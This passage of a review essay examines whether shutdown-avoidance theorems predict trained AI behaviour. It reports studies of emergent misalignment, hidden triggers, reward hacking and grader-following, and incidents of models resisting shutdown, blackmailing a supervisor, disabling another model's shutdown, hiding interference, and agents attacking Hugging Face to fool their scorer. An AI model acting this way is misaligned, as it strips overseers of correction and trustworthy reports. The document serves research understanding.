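Brown and Young's agents usually learned to reach their second goal quickly, so the second reward did redirect them within the training mazes. It is less clear what they do when the old and new goals appear together. In the invented example, an agent first trained on a red diamond still prefers it to a red cross after the second stage, whichever of the two that stage rewards. The second stage is therefore not retargetable from one object to the other. Swapping the objects in both stages, however, reverses the agent's preference. A training process can therefore be retargetable as a whole even if its last stage is not.

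The projection formula also implies that a developer could remove the effect of order by alternating between the two goals. Each further stage would bring the values of the red diamond and the red cross closer together, until both were worth 5. Brown and Young trained their agents for at most two stages, so they did not test this.

Early training can also damage an agent's ability to learn. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) updated a simulated four-legged robot's networks 100,000 times on its first 100 experiences, then trained it normally. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million more steps. In another test, they gave a failing agent's experience to a fresh copy, which learned quickly, so the problem was in the trained networks, not the data. Periodically resetting some or all of the layers while keeping the stored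 experience improved performance. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers now tend to attribute such failures to measurable changes in the network, such as neurons that have stopped responding, rather than to overfitting to early experience.

Developers would notice this kind of damage because the agent does badly at its new task. But Brown and Young's agents could do well at the new task while keeping the old preference, so a high reward in the second stage is no evidence that the preference is gone.

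The amount of early training may matter too. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a learner that counts how often its environment has rewarded it for completing a task and for following a rule of conduct. If the learner remembers everything, doubling its early experience of the rule doubles the task-only training needed to reverse what it learned. Early experience has a less lasting effect if the learner's memory is limited, and even a learner that still mostly follows the rule may break it occasionally. In the projection formula, by contrast, further training on the first goal makes no difference once its value has reached the target. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found that language models can also keep part of an earlier objective through a second stage of training.

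### Which findings might carry over

Brown and Young used one training algorithm, one network architecture and one type of maze. Of their findings, the greater weight of shape probably depends most on these choices. They attribute it to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, which are designed for images. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also found a preference for shape in image networks, and this preference grew sharply early in training.

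Other evidence suggests that the preference comes from the training data. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested networks on negatives, which keep the shapes in an image but change the colours. Networks that did equally well on ordinary images could differ greatly on negatives, so a convolutional network does not automatically rely on shape. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) taught an agent eight shape words and eight colour words, along with words that could refer to either. The agent took the ambiguous words to refer to colour. It developed a notable preference for shape only when the researchers taught it twenty shape words and no colour words. Applying latent policy gradients to a different kind of agent will therefore probably require measuring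 the saliencies again.

Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line, changing only the seed, and then gave them a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. Brown and Young's averages over many goal sequences should be fairly robust to this variation, but a single agent, such as the one that kept its preference for blue objects and diamonds, could be unusual.

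The method also requires the experimenter to list the relevant features in advance. This was easy in these mazes because Brown and Young built the objects from a short list of colours and shapes. Even so, adding up the values of separate features loses some information. When they fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices, the error was 0.1247, compared with 0.0921 when every object could have its own value. The method would also work poorly for the network that Mini and colleagues studied, because its choice between cheese and corner depended on the layout of the maze.

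Brown and Young fitted the saliency matrix to about 82,000 measurements of how agents chose between objects outside training. To predict an agent's response to shutdown in this way, a researcher would have to decide which features of a shutdown request matter, and then observe many other agents with known training histories responding to requests with those features.

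## Training experiments on language models

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) writes the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code or another model that judges its answers.

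The theorems are hard to apply to language models. If a state is the whole text so far, each new token creates a new state, and the model can never return to an old one. The shutdown theorem relies on recurrent states, so it doesn't apply under this definition. States can recur if we define them by the outside world instead, such as the files on a computer that the model controls. But the theorem's guarantee then depends heavily on how we choose to describe that world, as the lamp example showed.

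### What the model has learned before reinforcement learning

Unlike a maze agent, which starts with random weights, a language model starts reinforcement learning after it has been pretrained on a large amount of text and usually finetuned (trained further) on examples of good answers. Some responses are therefore already likely and others almost impossible, and the reward can only affect responses that the model produces.

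Suppose a model has two possible responses to a prompt, A and B, and its only adjustable number is the log-odds of B. If p is the probability of B, following the gradient of expected reward changes the log-odds at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p) × (reward for B − reward for A)

If only B earns reward, raising B's probability from 0.1% to 50% takes about 76 times as much training as raising it from 10% to 50%. In the swap test, if A starts at 99.9%, a short period of training produces a model that gives A, whether the training rewards A or B. The process is therefore retargetable only if training lasts long enough. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, and lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the main effects.

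Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which also preserves that model's behaviour. *The Path Not Taken* partly credits an anchor to the starting model for the fact that reinforcement learning changes few weights and causes less forgetting than finetuning on examples. The weight changes can also be very simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that one direction of change in the weights accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

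Earlier researchers found that random rewards, which carry no information, improved reasoning, but only in the Qwen family of models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes that random rewards can reinforce correct answers if the starting model already gives them with high probability and the training prompts are narrow enough. It compares a Qwen model with a strong bias towards mathematics to OLMo 3, which lacks this bias and whose scores do not improve in this way. Swapping random rewards around makes no difference on average, so the improvement in Qwen cannot come from a goal specified by the reward.

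Pretraining also links behaviours to one another, whereas the shutdown theorem allows the rewards for any two unvisited states to be swapped. Pretraining text describes honest people, saboteurs, conservatives and cheats, and the traits of each kind of person tend to occur together. If finetuning strengthens one trait, it may also strengthen the others.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an extreme example, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the original experiment. In each training example, the user requested Python code and the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without any warning. After finetuning on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations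 unrelated to code.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. The first contained secure code and did not cause the problem. The second contained the same insecure code as the original dataset, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. It did not cause the problem on ordinary test questions either. Since the assistant's answers were identical in the two insecure-code datasets, the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user asks for insecure code, the request explains the answer, so there is no need to assume that the assistant is malicious.

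After training on examples of insecure code, the models answered questions about history or medicine as a malicious person might, a type they had learned a lot about in pretraining. Countless other policies also write insecure code in the training examples but do something arbitrary elsewhere. If training had picked one of these at random, the answers would have been nonsense.

Harmless examples can have a similar effect. In a December 2025 study of what they called weird generalisation, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. The 90 questions asked for answers in a distinctive format. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When questions used the distinctive format, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses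 and gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated test questions. Under equal weighting, a favourite composer would carry no information about the model's name or its answers to unrelated questions.

Finetuning can also shift a model towards a familiar type that is not a villain. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat finetuned models on 200 dry economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The models' views shifted in the same direction on subjects far from economics. Data about musical taste, such as a preference for country music, had similar effects. The experiment is close to a swap test, which the training passes because reversing the slant of the answers reverses the slant of the views. But the researchers did not have to teach the models which views go together, because the models had learned that in pretraining.

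In these three studies, people chose the answers that the model learned to copy. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead studied models that discovered bad behaviour for themselves. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real models, some models learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. These models then misbehaved on unrelated tests. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) list deception and research sabotage among the behaviours that cheating might lead to.

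The size of this effect is uncertain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) followed up the work at the UK AI Security Institute. A reader of the paper pointed out that the rates of misalignment were low on all but one of the tests and that the error bars were fairly wide. Models prompted to hack were the most misaligned on average, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. Cheating may therefore lead to other bad behaviour quite strongly in one training set-up and hardly at all in another.

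A toy experiment suggests that a model can become many familiar types of character. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times with reinforcement learning, each time letting the model choose the reward for its own answers. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but no two resulting models were quite the same. One became a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and some claimed to have feelings. Most were recognisable characters, though one run produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. We may be able to predict from pretraining that a model will probably end up as some coherent character, but not which one.

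### Fixes that leave the behaviour under a trigger

Developers can try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing in good examples, by training on good examples afterwards, or by changing the prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues tested all three, and each reduced or eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then added cues resembling the training data to the questions.

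| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fishing |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for legitimate purposes | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

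In the second and third rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. In the last row, it was a note that the question was for a class. The last result did not hold for GPT-4o, where the rate stayed below 0.5%. The third row is fairly encouraging, since later training on good answers removed nearly all the bad behaviour even with the cue. Mixing in other data was much less effective. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o still looked safe on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers to 25% of questions with the cue.

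In the fish-recipe data, recipes were poisonous only when they contained fish, so the model unsurprisingly learned to behave differently around fish. But it also gave bad advice to someone bored on a fishing trip, even though the data contained only recipes. The training data determined when the model misbehaved, while the form of the misbehaviour seems to have come from the model's general knowledge of malicious behaviour. By contrast, a mouse that learns to go to the corner has picked up only a regularity in its training data.

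The third fix includes inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour or makes it unsurprising. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of ten training runs, the model called itself Hitler in at most 1% of responses when given no instruction. With the training instruction, the rate was nearly 100%, far above the original 31%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often made the model call itself Hitler again. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the model called itself Hitler only when given instructions very close to that prompt.

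Inoculation is less risky when a model trains on its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions with obvious lies. With the training instruction present, it gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the test questions after training on its own lies and to 21.6% after training on another model's lies. But training on its own responses did not help Qwen3-32B much. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven inoculation set-ups and warns that researchers can misread such experiments if the tests look different from the training data.

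These triggers make it harder to tell what training has done. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary questions may conclude that a fix has changed the model's character, when it has mainly changed the conditions under which the bad character appears.

### Following the grader or the user

The studies above show that training changes a model's behaviour beyond the training examples, but they do not show which goal reinforcement learning selects. When a grader always rewards what the developers intended, "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour. Both goals therefore belong to the training-compatible set, and training scores cannot distinguish them.

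Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model tends to follow its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They took a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, and finetuned two versions of it on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and company memos. In the first version's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while in the second's these preferences are reversed. Both versions then write code. If the first uses more double quotation marks than the second, the checkpoint tends to follow the grader, and if it uses fewer, the checkpoint tends to follow users.

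The documents describe only each party's preferences, so they contain no model behaviour to imitate. The two parties' preferences must also conflict. In early trials with documents about only one party, models attributed the same preferences to the others, so a change in behaviour did not show whose preferences the model was acting on.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. In one comparison, the grader version followed the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other tests, the method worked for the grader and leadership versions but not for the user version.

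They then studied four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, whether it conflicted with users, leadership or an invented European law. How the checkpoints weighed the other parties against each other changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

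They also tested whether the model would break a promise, which matters more than its punctuation. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then gets a coding task that it can complete by breaking the promise. According to one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. According to the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column gives the odds of breaking it under the first set of documents divided by the odds under the second.

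| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify records. The late checkpoint was therefore honest mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

If training picked a goal at random from all the compatible ones, a model's belief about the grader would have no consistent effect on quotation marks or promises. Højmark and colleagues found a consistent effect that grew with training, which is strong evidence that training is biased towards one familiar goal. However, their method can only compare the parties that the experimenters name, so another influence on the model could be stronger than the grader.

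The experiment also resembles Turner's swap test, except that the researchers swapped the model's beliefs about the reward instead of the reward itself. A model that follows its grader is easy to redirect by changing these beliefs. This gives developers little reassurance, because anyone else who can change the model's beliefs about the grader can redirect it too, and its aim is undefined when there is no grader.

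Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, and both models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

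The main result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it on OLMo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning may not have made OLMo 3 follow its grader, but Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get reliable results themselves, had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents were poorly adjusted. The evidence so far supports a claim about o3 and models that have learned to cheat, but not about reinforcement learning in general.

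### Why some traits spread

To predict which traits training will favour, we would need to replace equal weights with something measurable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the pressures that make some traits more common in a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying it empirically in several set-ups.

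*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Puria (2026) restates the earlier post's reasoning in *Puria's Shortform*. A model may act on any of several motivations, each leading to behaviour with some expected reward. When the behaviour earns a high reward, training strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of the others, and the change spreads to other tasks according to how similar they are to the one being trained.

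A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why variety in training environments matters. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, divided equally among several environments, and in each environment a local habit competes with a general strategy. Each step adds 0.1 to the log-weight of the local habit in that environment, and 0.02 to the log-weight of the general strategy in every environment. The general strategy's log-weight grows by a fifth as much per step, but it grows at all 1,000 steps, whereas a local habit's grows only during the steps in its own environment.

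| Environments | Gain of each local habit | Gain of the general strategy | Final odds of the general strategy, starting at 1 to 1,000 | Final odds, starting at 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | negligible | negligible |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 22 to 1 | 1 to 45 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 3,269 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

With ten environments, the general strategy wins from starting odds of 1 to 1,000 but not from 1 to 1,000,000. With twenty, it wins from both. *Physics of RL* likewise finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very unlikely.

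In the maze experiments, moving the cheese in a few levels was enough to correct a corner-seeking mouse, because seeking the corner then lost reward. More varied training does not correct a competent reward-seeker in this way, since it does whatever earns reward in each new environment. The variety may even remove habits specific to particular environments that would have competed with reward-seeking.

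Like reward-seeking, a tendency to do what developers intend works in every environment where the grader is right, and so do many ordinary skills. A reader of *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which generalises widely and is not a form of reward-seeking. Variety alone therefore favours general strategies over local ones, but does not determine which general strategy a model learns. That depends on how common each strategy is at the start of training and on how often the grader rewards something the developers did not want. Developers can try to measure both of these, unlike the size of an orbit.

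### Aims that affect retraining

When training starts from a capable model, the model's existing aims can affect the result. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses that the algorithm then strengthens or weakens. If the model has an aim and follows a new reward only to protect that aim from change, its responses score well, so training does not correct them. Swapping the reward would change what the model does while a grader is scoring it, but the aim could survive training on either reward.

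Højmark and colleagues count seeking approval in order to protect something else as one form of reward-seeking, because their method cannot distinguish it from valuing approval for its own sake. They cite earlier experiments in which training against bad behaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Such a model may learn what the grader rewards in particular settings without changing its preferences.

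A model can also be hard to redirect without acting strategically, as Brown and Young's maze agents were when old preferences blocked new ones. gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour the grader, and to place OpenAI's policies above users' requests, before Højmark and colleagues trained it to please users. The training made it favour users more, but on three of the four tests it still followed the grader slightly more than users. Højmark and colleagues think more varied data and longer training would probably have removed this gap, since it had been shrinking as they added both.

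## Tests and incidents involving finished systems

Several groups have tested language models in situations like the one in the shutdown theorem, where a model is partway through a task and one available action would end its run. Some models avoid that action, and how often they do so depends heavily on the details of the test. There are at least four possible explanations. The model may have a general tendency to keep its options open, as the theorem predicts. It may have a drive to finish its task or score well. It may be unsure which of its instructions takes priority. It may also be imitating how people and fictional machines behave in its training text.

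### Shutdown in the middle of a maths quiz

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) asked thirteen models to solve maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model saw a notice that running the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

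An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. *Existential Indifference* (2026) gives a peak of 97% for Palisade's tests despite explicit instructions not to interfere. This higher figure may come from runs in which Palisade put the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

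Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Their measure was stricter, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was to ask for the next problem. They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Model told in advance that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
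| Model told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the quiz | 100% |

In 500 runs each, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. A model that complies in all of 1,000 runs could still resist in up to about 0.3% of cases.

The 7% figure exaggerates the resistance, because the strict measure also counts cases where a model tries to save its answers before shutting down. Gemini sometimes issued no command, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown, so the results depended partly on whether it was told how to comply. In every case where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the maths or at least not losing its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility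 that the notice was part of the real puzzle.

The last version of the test is the most informative. A general tendency to stay on should still operate once the quiz is over, but all three models shut down every time. A drive to finish the task explains this well. Ambiguity in the instructions seems to matter mainly because it lets that drive influence behaviour, since Grok 4 usually resisted even the fairly clear instruction "shut down even if this interferes with your task".

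In the discussion under the post, one commenter argued that the models' reasoning was still a case of instrumental convergence, because they avoided shutdown as a means to something else. Clear instructions might suppress this in one test without stopping models from pursuing their goals by other harmful means. Another commenter distinguished a narrow version, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its assigned task, from a general one, in which training leaves a model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The narrow version is enough to explain the results. The distinction matters because the theorem is about goals an agent acquires in training, whereas the goal in the quiz came from the prompt and could be overridden by changing the prompt.

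### Requests to stop ordinary coding work

Newer models mostly stop when asked, if they can check who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6% on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

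In separate runs, the requests arrived as plain text that the models could not check. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake requests in files that the models read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
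| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The three models that most often ignored unsigned requests were rarely fooled by fake ones, so much of their apparent resistance may be caution about text from an unknown source. But the signature may not have caused all of the improvement, because the signed version also added instructions about a trusted operator and a reminder with each request.

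In 60.8% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model confirmed that the request was genuine and still carried on. Models may have done this because they wanted to finish the task. Telling a model that its task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three settings. In the developer sessions, the failure rate was 0.3%, against 2.7% for a plain request to stop. Cancelling a task removes the reason to finish it, but would not remove a general reason to stay on. Warning a model that it had nearly used up its budget sometimes pushed it to carry on. Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

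On the benchmarks, most models that failed to stop issued the next command of their task. In over half of the SWE-bench failures, they gave no reason for continuing. A model that continues in this way has done nothing to prevent a shutdown and need not have any aim concerning one.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested models in a fictional company, where a model could learn from its emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. In the best-known version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and models from other developers also resorted to blackmail. The threat of replacement sometimes led to blackmail even when replacement did not conflict with the model's assigned goal. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced but did not eliminate it, so unclear instructions are a weaker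 explanation here than in the quiz.

The main objection to the blackmail tests is that the designers put a damaging secret and a deadline in front of the model and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. Fortune (2026) cites researchers who found that the goal-emphasising language used in such tests almost never appears in companies' real prompts. We therefore can't use the blackmail rates from these tests to estimate how often deployed models would blackmail anyone.

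Anthropic later investigated why its own models had done it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and did not cover agents with tools. In the blackmail scenario, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which we should not expect if the cause were a general tendency to keep options open.

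Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about Claude's intended character, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, since good examples might suppress blackmail whatever produced it. But the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that reward during that stage caused the behaviour.

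Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test, according to The Next Web (2026). That score can be misleading, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

Newer models fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional research project would remove a model's internal representations related to introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, cast as an agent that had objected to the plan, interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. It suspected a test in 12 of the 20 runs. The researchers had adjusted the scenario partly to draw failures out of this model, so its rate can't be used to rank it against other models. But the same model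 nearly always stopped when asked in Biyani and colleagues' tests, so its response to a stop request was a poor guide to whether it would resist other kinds of control.

In experiments at the University of California, models also protected one another. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model, with which it had a friendly history, in 99.7% of trials. According to Fortune (2026), the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. The researchers told Fortune that the models may be copying how people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The shutdown theorem does not explain this behaviour, because it concerns only an agent's own shutdown.

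### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

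The test required each agent to break into a practice target using one specified flaw. Its designers estimated that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. Within hours, the agents on the board had a way to produce the correct final answer for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read their records and reject answers obtained by other means. OpenAI did not run such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

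METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers, allowing several motives for each. Of the 100 attackers, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping their peers. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

A drive to score well fits the agents' behaviour better than unclear instructions, which explain little of it. The agents knew that they would fail if they used another approach, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task, although some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. A drive to score well also agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning made o3 follow its grader more closely. A drive to complete the task as set would not explain why agents that considered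 their task impossible kept looking for ways to pass.

The agents' interest in credentials and infrastructure resembles the pursuit of generally useful resources that the power-seeking theorems are often taken to predict, but their attitude to their own survival does not fit that prediction. Several agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. One with a large remaining budget agreed to stop early because it believed it had already lost its chance of passing, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that aims for a passing score has little reason to continue once it can no longer pass.

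Fortune (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. This suggests that the agents turned to cheating because honest work had failed. If they had a general drive for resources, agents with easy tasks should have shown it too, although those agents may have finished before they found the board.

METR could not run experiments on the main model, so it could not change the agents' beliefs about the scorer and see what they did. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier called for investigations that trace the motives behind such incidents back to training, but that question was outside the agreed scope of this investigation.

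### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response to some change in the test.

| Change | General tendency to stay on | Drive to finish or score | Unclear instructions | Imitation of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Still resists | Complies | Complies | Depends on the story |
| Shutdown clearly takes priority | Complies only if obedience is stronger | Complies only if obedience is stronger | Complies | Depends on the story |
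| The AI has a different name | No change | No change | No change | May change |
| The model has already secured a top score | Still resists | Complies if it wants the score | No change | Depends on the story |

Giving clear priority instructions is the most common remedy, but it does little to identify the cause, because a model with any of these motives may still obey. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task is more informative. The test in the last row would distinguish wanting a good score from wanting to finish the work, which the quiz does not.

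*Existential Indifference* describes another approach, a test by Migliarini and colleagues (2026) in which a model decides whether new software should replace old. The model is sometimes told that it is the old system and sometimes that it is the proposed replacement. If it invents costs of switching only when it is the old system, it favours whichever role it has. That result would rule out an honest dislike of upgrades as the explanation, but not imitation, because a model playing a selfish machine would give the same answers.

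### The theorem's assumptions in these systems

Krakovna and Kramar proved their result for an idealised agent. The table compares their assumptions, including those built into the set-up, with the language models in these tests.

| Assumption | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | Unknown | Some behaviour is consistent, but much of it changes with the prompt |
| All compatible goals are equally likely | Fails | Training favours familiar goals, such as pleasing the grader |
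| States and actions are finite | Holds | A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on the length of its text |
| No reward is negative | Unknown | Models refuse some actions, perhaps because they count them as worse than nothing |
| The discount factor is high | Unknown | Agents can work for days, but nobody measured how they value distant outcomes |
| The agent cannot get back to training states | Depends on what counts as a state | See below |
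| The agent can keep returning to some new state | Depends on what counts as a state | See below |
| Training leaves the value of shutdown open | Fails | Pretraining text discusses shutdown, and some models have trained on similar scenarios |
| The agent knows its situation and acts optimally | Fails | Gemini doubted the shutdown notice, and the Hugging Face agents misjudged their scorer |

The theorem's two assumptions about movement between states are hard to satisfy together, because the agent must be able to revisit states, but only ones it did not meet in training. If a state is the whole text so far, a model can never return to any state. If a state is instead the condition of the files on a computer, a coding agent that ignores a stop request can go on to reach states very similar, and perhaps identical, to those it met in training.

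The theorem's guarantee does not apply when its assumptions fail, but a model can still resist shutdown for other reasons.

### When the prediction comes true anyway

The 88% to 95% in Schlatter and colleagues' quiz is close to the nine-tenths that the theorem guarantees when nine states qualify, but the quiz figure is a share of one model's runs, while the theorem's is a share of the goals that training might have produced. An optimal agent with a fixed goal would make the same choice in every run, except when options tie, so the relevant sample is the thirteen models rather than the thousands of runs. Models from the same developer are also not independent.

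More than one mechanism could also explain why a model resists shutdown. Suppose we initially consider a general tendency to stay on and a drive to finish the task equally likely, and either would make a model resist 90% of the time during the task. Seeing it resist during the task leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Suppose also that once the task is over, the general tendency would still make it resist 90% of the time, but the drive to finish would do so only 10% of the time. If the model then complies, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the drive to finish.

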